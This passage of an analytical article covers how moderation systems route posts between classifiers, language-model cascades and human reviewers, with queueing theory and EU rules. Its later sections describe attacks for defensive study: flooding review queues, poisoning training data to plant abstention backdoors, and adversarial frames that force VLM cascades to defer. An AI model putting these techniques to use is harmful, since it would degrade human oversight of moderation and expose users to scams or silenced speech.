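When each reviewer's workload is limited, a system can no longer assign posts one at a time. Suppose Ana has a 95% chance of judging a first post correctly and a 90% chance for a second, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%, and each has time for only one post. Giving the first post to Ana, the better reviewer for it, leaves the second to Ben, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Giving the first to Ben and the second to Ana raises the expected number to 1.80.

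The method Alves and colleagues propose, DeCCaF, solves this assignment problem for a whole batch of cases. It has three parts:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that a case is a violation (in their tests, fraud).
2. A second model takes the case and the identity of a reviewer, and estimates the probability that this reviewer would judge it correctly.
3. A constraint solver assigns every case in the batch to the classifier or to a reviewer so that the expected cost of mistakes is as low as possible and nobody exceeds their limit.

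DeCCaF needs only one reviewer's opinion on each training case, whereas earlier methods needed every reviewer's, because its second model learns from the whole team's decisions at once. The operator enters the workload limits when assigning cases, not during training, so a change in the rota doesn't require a new model. Some other methods discourage overuse of a reviewer by adding a fixed penalty for consulting them, but that penalty doesn't change when the reviewer is on holiday.

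Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on financial fraud alerts with various teams of nine analysts, and it reduced the cost of misclassification by 8.4% on average. The analysts were all simulated, though their errors depended on the features of each case, which is more realistic than the common practice of making a simulated expert perfect on some categories and random on others. A bank also often learns later whether a payment was fraudulent, while a moderation platform may have only another person's opinion to check a decision against.

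Recent theoretical work is about which surrogate losses suit systems with several experts. Bayes-consistency compares a method with the best possible rule, which the network in use may be unable to represent. An H-consistency bound limits how far the system loss can be from the best achievable within H, the family of rules the operator is training. Realizable H-consistency means that if some rule in H makes no mistakes, minimising the surrogate loss leads to such a rule.

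*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) proves H-consistency bounds for two-stage training with several experts, and realizable H-consistency if the cost function is constant. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that an earlier two-stage loss had the bounds but not realizable H-consistency, and aims to close such gaps. Montreuil's *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* also derives the best routing rules and shows which surrogate losses lead to them. These results concern accuracy, so a system trained with a perfectly consistent loss can still send a good reviewer more posts than she can read.

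### When to let a post into the queue

A post that waits three days for review may have had nearly all its readers by then. Lykouris and Weng build this into a model of moderation, in a paper whose 2025 version has the title *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*. In the June 2024 version, each post has a harm score for every period it is online. A positive score means the platform should remove it, and a negative one means users benefit from it. The classifier knows only the post's type, meaning the features it can extract, and how harm varies among posts of that type. The system makes three decisions:

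- Classification: it leaves the post up or removes it on arrival, and this stands unless a reviewer reverses it.
- Admission: it puts the post in the review queue or leaves it out.
- Scheduling: it chooses which waiting post the next free reviewer reads.

Let r be the expected loss per period from the better of the two automatic decisions, and ℓ the number of periods in which people would view the post. Without review, the expected loss is rℓ. With a review after d periods, the expected loss is rd if people would still be viewing the post by then, and rℓ otherwise.

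The value of r can be high for posts that look safe on average. Suppose nine in ten posts of one type have a harm of −1 and the tenth, a scam, has a harm of 5. The average is −0.4, so the classifier leaves them all up, at an expected loss of 0.5 per period. Now suppose every post of another type has a harm of 0.05. The average is much closer to the borderline, but removing every post is right, so a reviewer has nothing to correct and r is zero. A review band based on average harm could easily include the second type and miss the scams.

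The algorithm, called BACID, admits a post if

β · r · ℓ ≥ Q

where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The left side is the loss that a review could avoid, scaled by a constant β. The right side is the estimated cost of delay, since a new arrival takes up reviewers' time that later posts will need, and a long queue shows that this time is scarce. With K types and a longest lifetime of ℓₘₐₓ, Lykouris and Weng set β to 1/√(Kℓₘₐₓ).

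For four types that all last 2,500 periods, β is 1/100. The algorithm would admit a post of the scam type if no more than 12 were waiting, and a post of a type with r = 0.08 if no more than two were waiting. When a reviewer is free, the algorithm takes the oldest post from the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed. That product doesn't include harm, but types with more at stake can build up longer queues, so they tend to get more of the reviewers' time.

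Lykouris and Weng measure average regret, the extra loss per period compared with an idealised platform. That platform knows the arrival rates and staffing in advance and suffers no delays, but it has to fit the reviews into the capacity available within windows of w periods. BACID's average regret is at most of the order of

w√(Kℓₘₐₓ) + K

They also construct a case in which every deterministic policy that doesn't change over time has a regret of at least √ℓₘₐₓ/6, so no such policy can improve on the square root. The square root comes from the choice of β. A larger β admits more posts, which keeps the loss from unreviewed posts closer to the ideal, within w/β. But it also allows longer queues, which add a loss that grows like βKℓₘₐₓ. At β = 1/√(Kℓₘₐₓ), both terms are of the order of √(Kℓₘₐₓ) for a fixed w.

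### Why fixed thresholds fail

Suppose one post arrives in every period and the only reviewer needs two periods on average to read one. The idealised platform reviews half of the posts and loses 0.5rℓ per period. A platform that reviews nothing loses rℓ per period. If a platform admits every post to the review queue, the queue grows by half a post per period on average, and eventually posts are reviewed only after their lifetime has ended. For both of these platforms, regret grows in proportion to the posts' lifetime. Making the lifetime 100 times as long multiplies their regret by 100, but multiplies BACID's bound by only ten.

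With a fixed threshold, reviewers sit idle if every arriving post falls outside the review band, and the backlog grows if too many fall inside. Even a threshold that suits average traffic can cause either problem, because the numbers of posts and available reviewers fluctuate.

Lykouris and Weng simulated this over 500,000 periods with two invented types of post. One type was mostly harmless, with an average harm of −1, and the other was borderline, with an average of 0.1. Reviewers could finish 0.45 posts per period for 4,000 periods, then 0.1 for 1,000, and this cycle repeated. They compared BACID with five policies that ignore the queue: review nothing, review everything, review only the first type, review only the second, and admit posts at rates that follow the staffing schedule.

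With a lifetime of 500 periods, BACID's regret stayed close to zero, while the other five policies had much higher regret. As the lifetime increased from 50 to 500 periods, the regret of the policies that ignored the queue generally grew in proportion to the lifetime.

Reviewing only borderline posts fails by a small margin, because these posts arrive at a rate of 0.4 per period and reviewers can finish only 0.38 on average. The backlog therefore grows by about 100 posts in each cycle of 5,000 periods, and after 100 cycles it would contain about 10,000. If reviewers always take the oldest post first, a new post would then wait about 26,000 periods for a review that is of no use after 500. Under that rule, a borderline band only 5% too wide is enough to make review worthless.

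The simulation used random numbers in place of posts and assumed that reviewers never erred. It also gave BACID the distribution of harm within each type. The case against thresholds that ignore the queue doesn't depend much on these details, but the size of BACID's advantage on a real platform is unknown.

*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) adds a model whose reliability drifts. Its best policy moves the threshold to send more cases to human review while the model is unreliable. The paper also identifies a limit on arrivals and drift combined, beyond which no policy can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing forever. The operator then has to hire more reviewers or accept more mistakes.

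### Learning only from reviewed posts

A real platform has to learn how harmful each type of post is, but it gets labels only for the posts it reviews. Statisticians call this selective sampling. The usual remedy is optimism. When a type has few labels, the system estimates the benefit of reviewing it to be as high as the data allow. It then reviews more posts of that type, and the estimate becomes accurate.

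Lykouris and Weng show how optimism can fail when posts have to queue. In their example, 50% of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. Text posts stay relevant 96 times as long as videos, and many are already waiting when the first videos arrive. The system admits videos to the queue but always schedules from the longer text queue. Over T periods, the probability that reviewers never see a video is at least 1 − 2/T. The system then has no evidence that videos are harmful, so it leaves them all up.

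They also simulated a milder version over 100,000 periods, in which text posts lasted only ten times as long as videos. The optimistic system again reviewed no videos, although about 38,000 would have arrived, some 36,000 of them harmful.

One remedy is a separate queue for posts the system needs labelled. When the system can't yet tell whether a type of post is harmful on average, it puts a post of that type in this queue, and reviewers take it before any other. The queue holds only one post at a time, which limits the time reviewers spend on these posts. In a simulation, a system with this queue soon learned that videos were mostly harmful.

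With logarithmic factors left out, the regret of this version is of the order of

√(Kℓₘₐₓ) + Kℓₘₐₓ/√T

for a fixed window. The second term is the cost of learning, and it shrinks as the platform gains experience. Real posts have far too many combinations of features for the system to learn about each type separately. A third version estimates harm as a linear function of d features and groups types that take about equally long to review. Its worst-case regret is of the order of ℓₘₐₓ^(2/3) + ℓₘₐₓ^(7/6) · d/√T, which no longer depends on the number of types but grows faster with the lifetime.

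All versions assume that the harm within each type of post never changes. Once the system is confident that a type is harmless, it stops putting posts of that type in the labelling queue. If people later start using a harmless dance video format for dangerous dares, the system may be slow to detect the change.

### Reviewers who disagree, err and tire

Human error is well documented, but few studies document it among working moderators. Even the experts in the RuleSafe-VL test misjudged some cases, and the raters in Yadav's data often disagreed about what was toxic.

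A platform can reduce mistakes by having more than one person review each post. If two reviewers each err on 10% of posts, independently of each other, they will disagree on 18% and both be wrong on 1%. With a third reviewer to settle disagreements, the error rate falls to 2.8%, at an average of 2.18 reviews per post. The imaginary platform's 2,000 daily reviews would then cover only about 917 posts, not enough for a band of 1,500. And if all three reviewers misread a badly written rule in the same way, the extra reviews won't correct the mistake. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would more often require several reviewers to agree before removing content.

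Because reviewers tire, their error rate depends on how much they have already reviewed. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research showing that attention declines during long, repetitive tasks. It also cites a report of a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases, compared with a typical 50. This single incident doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls.

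Their method, FALCON, therefore assumes a curve. A simulated reviewer improves during a short warm-up and then declines. After the peak, accuracy on the next case is

base + (peak − base) / (1 + exp[k(n − n₀)])

where n is the number of cases reviewed so far, n₀ is the point halfway through the decline and k sets how steep it is. In one of their examples, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and sinks towards 70%, with k = 0.1 and the halfway point at 37.5% of the session length. For a session of 200 cases, this reviewer would be about 98% accurate after 50 reviews and 72% after 100. A case on which the classifier is 75% accurate should go to her in the first situation but not in the second.

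Each review makes the reviewer's next one less reliable, so comparing the classifier's and reviewer's error rates case by case is not enough. FALCON learns a policy by trial and error on simulated sessions. At each step, the policy uses the current case and the number of reviews so far to choose between the classifier and the reviewer. Training rewards correct decisions and penalises the policy if the share of cases it sends to the reviewer falls outside a set range. A range of 55% to 65%, for example, leaves about 40% of cases to the classifier.

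Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four image collections and report that it was more accurate than existing deferral methods at the same coverage, including with simulated reviewers whose fatigue patterns were not in its training data. The result shows that a policy can exploit fatigue that follows this kind of curve, but they didn't measure whether real moderators tire this way. The simulated reviewer makes errors at random, regardless of how hard the image is, and doesn't recover until the next session. The simulation also leaves out breaks and the effect of distressing content. The tests sent reviewers a large share of the cases, while the imaginary platform sends them 1.5%.

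If moderators do tire in roughly this way, the longer queue and less accurate reviews on a busy day are both reasons to narrow the review band.

### Complaints and the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms make the first moderation decision automatically but requires human involvement when users complain. Under Article 20, users must be able to complain free of charge for at least six months after the decision, whether the platform removed their post or declined to act on a post they reported. The platform must decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". This wording leaves room for software to sort complaints or suggest an answer. Micro and small enterprises are generally exempt.

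The Act also requires platforms to disclose some information about their review systems. A platform that restricts a post must tell the author whether it used automated means. Its transparency reports must include the number of complaints it received, how often it reversed its decisions, and indicators of how accurate its automated tools are. The largest platforms must also report how many people moderate content in each official EU language.

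Reversals can make the error rate for removals look higher or lower than it is. On the imaginary platform, 150 of the 3,000 posts removed automatically each day didn't break the rule, so the true error rate is 5%. Suppose half of those 150 authors complain, along with 225 of the 2,850 whose posts did break the rule, and reviewers judge all 300 complaints correctly. They reverse 75 decisions, which is 25% of complaints but only 2.5% of removals. These figures also leave out the 300 violations that the classifier missed, unless someone reports them.

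Those complaints also take up 300 reviews a day, more than half of the capacity left after the review band. In return, the platform gets labels for automatic decisions that no one would otherwise check, though almost all of these labels are for removals.

Meta published a broader estimate in January 2025. It said it had removed millions of items a day in the previous month, less than 1% of all content, and that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. That is two to four times the imaginary platform's rate of wrong removals. Meta gave this estimate while explaining why it would relax its enforcement.

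### A larger model before the person

A larger model can settle many of the posts that a small, fast classifier is uncertain about. In a cascade, the platform sends uncertain posts to the larger, slower model first, and people review only those it can't settle. Meta said in the same announcement that it had begun using large language models to give a second opinion on some content before acting on it.

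In learning to defer, the larger model counts as another expert, with its own error rate and a lower price. Suppose it reads the 1,500 posts that fall in the imaginary platform's band each day, decides 1,000 of them with an error rate of 8% and passes 500 to reviewers. If reviewers never erred, the cascade would add 80 mistakes a day. If they err on 10% of posts, they would have made 100 mistakes on those 1,000 posts, so the cascade prevents 20. It also frees 1,000 reviews, which the platform could use for random checks or for posts just outside the band. Leaving mistakes aside, the cascade is worth its cost if reading a post with the larger model costs less than two thirds as much as a human review.

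The operator has to measure the larger model's error rate on the posts the small model was unsure about, because a model that classifies 97% of all posts correctly may do far worse on these. The two models may also share training data and make the same mistakes, in which case the larger model adds little. If the larger model fails to detect that context is missing, as several models did in the RuleSafe-VL test, the cascade could make confident decisions on the posts that most need human review.

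Queues complicate the choice further. Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, study a customer service system in which a chatbot handles each request first and a human agent takes over when necessary. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) likewise combines language models with human experts whose queues are congested. In moderation, a cascade also limits what the platform can learn. Reviewers would label only the hardest 500 of the 1,500 posts in the band, so the platform would have fewer labels for detecting that the larger model had started to get the other 1,000 wrong.

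## Inputs crafted to be sent to review

An outsider can misuse a review queue by making the classifier abstain on posts it would otherwise have decided, which is called forced deferral. He may achieve his goal even if reviewers judge every one of these posts correctly.

An attacker may want his content sent to review because it gives him time. Suppose a fraudster's advert for concert tickets would score 0.95 and be removed at once. He rewords it so that it scores 0.6, and the platform leaves posts up until someone has reviewed them. He can now collect payments until a reviewer reaches the advert, which only has to stay up until the concert. Another attacker may not care what happens to his own posts. He submits hundreds of harmless posts that the classifier will be unsure about, so that reviewers have no time for threats against a candidate he dislikes, or so that the operator has to pay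 for useless reviews. A third attacker may want a particular decision-maker, such as a person he expects to be more lenient than the classifier.

Security researchers distinguish attacks on availability, which make a system slow or unusable, from attacks on integrity, which aim for a wrong output. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) survey attacks that make machine-learning systems slower or more expensive to run. They warn that such an attack can leave every prediction unchanged, so an operator who monitors only accuracy may miss it. Their survey is about computing time, but the warning also applies to reviewers' time. If an attacker sends 1,500 harmless posts into the imaginary platform's review band, the platform's coverage falls from 98.5% to 97%, but its selective risk stays at 0.46%.

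### A flood of 1,500 posts a day

If the attacker adds those 1,500 posts every day, the platform's traffic grows by only 1.5%, but the number of posts that need review doubles to 3,000 a day. Reviewers can read 2,000 a day, so they give up their 500 random checks of automatic decisions on the first day, and the backlog still grows by 1,000 posts a day. After five days, 5,000 posts are waiting. If reviewers take the oldest first, a new post waits 2.5 days.

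If the flood stops after five days, reviewers need another ten to clear the backlog, because the usual 1,500 posts a day leave them time for only 500 more. The platform therefore goes 15 days without random checks, which would have uncovered about 34 mistakes. If the 300 daily complaints need the same reviewers, the backlog grows by 1,300 a day during the attack, shrinks by only 200 a day afterwards, and takes more than a month to clear.

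Who suffers depends on what the platform does with posts while they wait. On the fifth day, half of the 5,000 waiting posts are the attacker's. The other 2,500 come from ordinary users, and if 40% of them break the rules, as is usual in this band, the two possible policies have these effects:

| Policy for waiting posts | Effect on ordinary users' posts after five days |
|---|---|
| They stay visible | About 1,000 rule-breaking posts are online |
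| The platform holds them back | About 1,500 acceptable posts are missing |

The first policy suits the ticket fraudster, and the second suits someone who wants to silence others. By flooding the queue before an election, such an attacker might delay a correction to a false rumour about polling stations until after the vote. His own posts disappear too, but he loses nothing by that.

A platform can decide for each type of post whether to hold it back or leave it online while it awaits review. Holding back adverts for 2.5 days does less harm than holding back news, and leaving a doubtful joke online does less harm than leaving up someone's home address. This limits the damage, but attackers can learn from it which types of post to imitate. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022), which discusses the detection of child sexual abuse images, describes an even worse outcome for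 held content. An adversary subverts the detection system so that a message never reaches a moderator or receives a decision, and stays unsent indefinitely.

According to Gu and colleagues, whether extra work in one part of a system makes the whole system fail depends on how much slack the system has, whether the work accumulates and what happens to late results. On the imaginary platform, a flood of up to 500 posts a day only uses up slack, but a larger one creates a backlog that carries over to the next day.

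### Tampering with the classifier's training

To flood the review queue, an attacker needs posts that the classifier will be uncertain about. An attacker with no access to the classifier can find them by writing borderline posts and seeing which ones take a long time to get a decision, since a delay suggests human review. An attacker with access to the classifier's training can make it uncertain about chosen posts before submitting them.

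Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, tested this on systems that use a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no change below a set size could alter the classifier's label for an image. The system uses the label if the proof succeeds; otherwise it abstains and turns to a fallback, which may be a person. The attacker tampers with the classifier's training so that the certifier usually fails on images carrying a mark the attacker chose, while the classifier behaves normally on other images.

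They studied two kinds of access. In one, the attacker supplies the finished classifier, as an outside contractor might. In the other, he can only add tampered examples to the training data, and in most tests these amounted to 1% of the original data. The images were handwritten digits and German traffic signs. The table gives the share of marked images that the certifier could certify:

| Images and training method | Attacker's access | Certified without the attack | Certified after the attack |
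|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, trained for certification | Supplies the classifier | 94.8% | 0% |
| Digits, ordinary training | Adds 1% to the data | 88.3% | 3.5% |
| Digits, trained for certification | Adds 1% to the data | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| Traffic signs, trained for certification | Adds 1% to the data | 83.0% | 40.8% |

The rows allow different amounts of change to the image, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. According to the paper's summary, tampering with 1% of the data can reduce certification by up to 95 percentage points, but the detailed results attribute the 95-point fall to the attacker who supplies the classifier. The largest reported fall from tampering with 1% of the data is about 85 points, from 88.3% to 3.5%, and another experiment with the same settings left 15.6% certified.

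Ordinary tests would probably not reveal the tampering. On unmarked digits, accuracy hardly changed and certification fell by at most six points. Lorenz and colleagues also tried three defences designed for backdoors that cause a particular wrong label. Two detected nothing, because this attack doesn't favour any one label. The third, which removes rarely active parts of the network, raised certification of marked digits from 15.6% to 38%, compared with 90.8% for unmarked ones.

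The attack had a different result when the classifier was trained to withstand the largest changes tested. The certifier still certified 93.6% of marked digits after the 1% attack, but classifiers trained this way labelled only 8.8% of marked digits correctly on average. The certifier had proved that the labels were stable, but most of them were wrong. An operator would see no rise in abstentions, and nobody would review the errors.

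To estimate what an attack costs the operator, Lorenz and colleagues use a simple formula:

average cost per item = cost of the classifier + abstention rate × cost of the fallback

They estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a classifier. If a review takes 1 unit of time and the classifier takes 0.001, then at the certification rates in the third row of the table, the average time for a marked image rises about 23-fold, from 0.029 to 0.663 units.

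One of their hypothetical examples is an app store that scans new apps for malware and sends those it can't certify to manual review. The attacker hides his mark in a software library that many developers use. Honest developers then trigger reviews whenever they submit an update, so limits on the attacker's own account don't help.

The study used small networks and did not test whether the attack would overload real reviewers. Certifiers work poorly on larger networks. For a larger traffic-sign classifier, the certifier could not certify any image at one of the tested sizes of input change, even without an attack. Moderation systems also rely more often on confidence scores than on certifiers. The experiments show that an attacker can plant a tendency to abstain that ordinary accuracy tests miss, but they don't show how easy this would be in a large content classifier.

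### Choosing who decides

In a system with several reviewers or models, an attacker can also try to influence which of them gets his case. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which the operator trains a router to assign cases to existing decision-makers. The attacker makes small changes to an input to mislead the router. The researchers assume that these changes don't affect the decision-makers' answers.

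The attacker may want the input sent to any decision-maker who is worse than the best one, or to a specific one. In the paper's example of the second goal, a medical system pays specialists for each case, so an attacker could direct cases to a partner and share the fees. On a moderation platform, an attacker would more likely look for a lenient or inexperienced reviewer.

The main experiment used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with one model and three simulated experts. Each expert had a 94% chance of being right about the classes assigned to it. The third expert had only a few classes, and the attacker knew this. The researchers compared an ordinary router with one trained by their defence, SARD:

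| Attacker's aim | Accuracy, ordinary router | Accuracy, SARD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Any worse decision-maker | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| First expert | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Second expert | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Third, weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

A router scores every decision-maker and picks the one with the highest score. SARD trains the router to pick well on ordinary inputs and adds a penalty based on the most that an input change below a set size could shift the gaps between scores. The router therefore learns to keep those gaps stable. Montreuil and colleagues prove, under some assumptions about the family of routers, that nearly minimizing a related loss also brings the router close to the best possible allocation under attack. The operator has to choose the size limit beforehand, and the proof doesn't cover larger changes.

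In this experiment, SARD lowers accuracy by 5.8 points when there is no attack. If every mistake counts equally, SARD makes fewer mistakes overall under the untargeted attack only when more than about 15% of inputs are hostile. For the attack that favours the weak expert, the threshold is about 10%. The loss without an attack can be much smaller. In a test on detecting objects in photographs, SARD scored 43.9 without an attack, compared with 44.4 for the ordinary system. Under attack, SARD's score fell to 39.0 and the ordinary system's fell to 9.7.

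No people took part in these tests. The experts in the second and third, on house prices and photographs, were other models. But a moderation platform does have something like a router. *QUEST* (2021), which describes the simulator Facebook built for its review operation, explains that the system assigns jobs to queues by their attributes, such as hate speech in a particular market. An outsider could try to make his post resemble a different kind of violation so that a less suitable team gets it. According to Lykouris and Weng's summary of Meta's practice, a reviewer can transfer a job to another queue. That corrects the mistake if she notices it, but the post then needs a second review.

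In *FORCED DEFERRAL*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked cascades in which a small model and a larger one answer questions about images. The experiments involved no human reviewers. The attacker is a user who wants the larger model's better answers while the provider pays for them. He can study the small model, or one from the same family, but doesn't know how the provider measures confidence or where it sets the threshold. He adds the same patterned frame to all his images and leaves the questions unchanged.

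The researchers tested two pairs of models, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL families, on three sets of multiple-choice questions. They set the thresholds so that the small model would forward a chosen share of ordinary questions. With the frame, it forwarded nearly all questions under most settings, even when the chosen share was small. On one set of questions, the frame lowered the small Gemma model's average probability for its answer from 0.87 to 0.04.

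The attacker also got better answers. At a threshold meant to pass on 10% of questions, the accuracy of the Gemma cascade rose with the frame on all three sets:

| Question set | Test questions | Accuracy without the frame | Accuracy with the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 117 | 74.4% | 89.7% |
| MMMU | 910 | 40.2% | 55.1% |
| ScienceQA | 2,017 | 74.8% | 87.3% |

If the small model costs 1 unit per question and the larger model costs 10, the provider expects to spend an average of 2 units per question. A framed image that goes to the larger model costs 11. Liu and colleagues tried to disable the frame by compressing the images, adding noise or reducing the number of colours. Compression worked best, but none of these restored normal behaviour. A frame developed on one set of questions also worked on the other two.

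The results are less worrying for human reviewers than the near-total rerouting suggests. The larger model could still answer most of the framed questions in two of the three sets, so a moderation cascade might settle many such posts before they reached a person. To fill the human queue, an attacker would have to make both models unsure, which the study didn't test. Reviewers would also notice hundreds of images with the same strange frame. But the study shows that keeping the threshold secret is a weak defence.

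### Feints that exhaust attention

A flood of inputs can lower the quality of human review as well as delay it. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, analyse an attacker who triggers many alerts with feints and hides a real attack among them. Their example is the control room of a nuclear power plant, where operators must inspect warnings as they appear.

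In the simplest version of their model, an operator needs time τ to judge an alert but turns to the next one as soon as it arrives. If alerts arrive at random at an average rate β, she finishes judging an alert with probability e^(−βτ). For example, if she needs two minutes per alert and one arrives per minute on average, she finishes 13.5% of them. If feints triple the rate of alerts, she finishes 0.25%.

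Huang and Zhu propose making some alerts less conspicuous, so that the operator turns only to every m-th one. The chance that she finishes an alert she has started is then

Σ e^(−βτ) (βτ)ⁿ / n!, with the sum running from n = 0 to m − 1

With the same invented figures, this rule makes a large difference:

| | Alerts per hour | Finished if she turns to every alert | Finished under the best such rule |
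|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 60 | 8 | 14, turning to every third |
| Flood of feints | 180 | fewer than 1 | 17, turning to every ninth |

But during the flood, she never looks at 160 of the 180 alerts, and the real attack may be among them. In Huang and Zhu's simulations, the better policy depended on the penalty for leaving an alert unexamined. When the penalty was very high, operators did best by looking at as many alerts as possible, however briefly. When it was similar in size to the benefit of a correct decision, ignoring some alerts lowered the overall risk, up to a point.

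*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) uses a fuller model that includes the operator's expertise, stress and reluctance to abandon an inspection she has begun. Its algorithm learns from the results of past inspections which categories of alert to make less conspicuous, and it reduced the simulated risk by up to 20%. In the simulations, the most destructive floods of feints took more resources than the attacker could sustain, so defenders can also protect themselves by increasing the resources each feint requires.

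Neither paper tested human operators. For moderators, a new post also normally waits in the queue instead of interrupting the review in progress, so the formula is a better fit for teams that watch live video or handle emergencies than for teams that work through old posts. A backlog could still lead ordinary moderators to hurry, or to work longer hours and tire.

An attacker who floods the review queue with violent images could also leave reviewers unable to work for longer than it takes to review the posts. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes reviewers' well-being as a critical concern because content can be graphic, and lists counselling and group therapy among the measures platforms may provide.

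### False reports and the lack of field evidence

Posts also enter the review queue when users report them, so an attacker can put a post there without confusing a classifier. He can file a false report about his own post or somebody else's.

Techdirt, a technology news site, described such a case in which it was the target. Someone told Cloudflare, which provides security and other services for websites, that Techdirt was spreading malware to its visitors. Cloudflare's staff were working through a backlog of phishing reports and processed many of them in bulk, including this one, which nobody read. For a few hours, visitors saw a warning that Techdirt was a phishing site. A few days earlier, the security company Palo Alto Networks had rejected a similar request. Cloudflare corrected the mistake quickly and apologised.

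Ordinary spam and scams had created the backlog, and they made the false report harder to spot. Nothing suggests that the person who filed the report had also caused the backlog. The case therefore shows the damage a backlog can do, but it is not an example of forced deferral.

Techdirt argues that requiring a person to read every report would lengthen the backlog and leave real scams online, and that a tired reviewer might have missed the false report anyway. It also complains that laws such as the Digital Services Act often seem to be written as if people who report content mean well. Article 23 of the Act does require online platforms to suspend, after a warning, the processing of notices and complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. But this rule would not have stopped a first false report from an unknown person.

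No platform appears to have published a case in which outsiders made a moderation classifier abstain in order to overload its reviewers. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* treats this risk as inherent in any moderation system that involves people, and describes a hypothetical adversary who sends large amounts of material that the system detects as child sexual abuse images. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of how AI affects review workloads, acknowledges that content moderation and fraud detection would need a different treatment because people deliberately exploit gaps in scrutiny.

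Such attacks may have happened even though no cases have been published. Doubtful posts also rise suddenly after a terrorist attack or a contested election, so a deliberate flood can be hard to recognise, and a platform that did recognise one would have little reason to disclose it. Attackers may also prefer false reports, which require no knowledge of the classifier.

### Defences and their costs

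The operator first has to notice the flood. It can track the share of posts that go to review, broken down by account age, topic and type of content. On the imaginary platform, a jump from 1.5% to 3% would be obvious, but the operator couldn't tell from that figure alone whether the cause was an attack or a busy news day. Unusual repetition or many new accounts would make an attack more likely.

Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work that enters an expensive stage from limits on the results that leave it. Limits on results don't save any work. If a platform capped the number of posts its reviewers could remove each day, they would still have to read every post sent to them. Effective limits have to apply before a reviewer opens the post, and Gu and colleagues warn that such limits reduce usefulness and fairness.

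The effects of three measures on the flood of 1,500 crafted posts a day can be compared under favourable assumptions:

| Measure | Reviews needed per day | Random checks per day | Backlog after five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| At most three reviews per account per day; the attacker has 100 accounts | 1,800 | 200 | 0 |
| Grouping near-duplicates; the attacker uses 50 basic texts | 1,550 | 450 | 0 |
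| Reserving 100 random checks per day | 3,000 | 100 | 5,500 |

Limiting each account to three reviews a day makes each crafted post more expensive, because the attacker then needs 500 accounts to maintain the full flood. But a local newspaper covering a murder trial may have ten doubtful posts a day, leaving seven over the limit. If the classifier decides those, anyone who has used up their three reviews knows that no person will read their next post. Moving the extra posts to the back of the queue avoids this but delays the newspaper. Neither version stops the attack through a shared software library, because each honest developer submits only one or two marked apps.

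For false reports, the equivalent is to give less weight to people who have filed bad reports before. In the comments under Techdirt's article, one reader recommended keeping a record of how accurate each person's reports had been. Another replied that an attacker could build up a good record with genuine reports and then misuse or sell the account, and that most reports might come from people with no record.

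Platforms already group near-duplicates to save reviewers' time, according to *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*. Grouping works very well against an attacker who copies his posts, but hardly at all against one who uses a language model to write each post afresh. Applying one decision to a whole group also means that a mistake affects more posts. For example, if a reviewer removes a racist slogan, the system may also remove posts that quote the slogan to condemn it. If reviewers read several posts from each large group, they would reduce this risk and still save most of the work.

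Ranking posts by likely harm can determine which ones wait, though it doesn't shorten the queue. Lykouris and Weng report that Meta ranks the jobs in each queue by a value that depends on predicted views, predicted severity and review time. Harmless posts from accounts with no followers would sink to the bottom, so the backlog would consist mainly of the attacker's own posts, but a threat that only one person will ever see might sink with them. An attacker can also imitate the most severe violations. The flood of apparent child abuse images is so difficult to handle because a platform can hardly put such images at the end of the queue.

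The load-aware admission rule by Lykouris and Weng would contain a flood of posts of a single type, because it stops admitting posts of a type once too many of them are waiting. It then excludes honest posts of that type too. If nine in ten arriving posts of the type are crafted, about nine in ten of the posts reviewed from that type will be the attacker's.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, since an attacker may be able to trigger it on every input. The imaginary platform would need enough reviewers for 100,000 posts a day, 50 times as many as it has. Lorenz and colleagues also want guarantees on how often an attacker can make a system abstain, but under the batch guarantee by Goldwasser and colleagues, an attacker can still add one review for every post he replaces. A platform that relies on human reviewers therefore needs a second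 fallback for posts they don't have time to review. It has to decide in advance which of those posts to leave up and which to hold back, and it can test these choices by adding artificial floods of posts to a queue simulator like Facebook's.

Reserving some reviews for random checks keeps those checks going during a flood. Keeping all 500 a day would leave only 1,500 daily reviews for the queue, and after five days of the flood a new post would wait five days instead of 2.5. Keeping 100 a day would increase the wait only to 2.9 days. Those checks would find about 14 mistakes in a month, enough to estimate the classifier's error rate to within roughly half of its value. That estimate is crude, but it would be enough to detect a tripling of the error rate during the flood. Lykouris and Weng's objection that reserved reviews may go to waste is weaker here, because without reserved reviews an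 attacker can decide when the checks stop.

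## Inputs crafted to avoid review

Review evasion is harder for the operator to notice than forced deferral, because forced deferral makes the review queue grow. In review evasion, the classifier labels the post confidently, so the post never enters the queue and no person looks at it.

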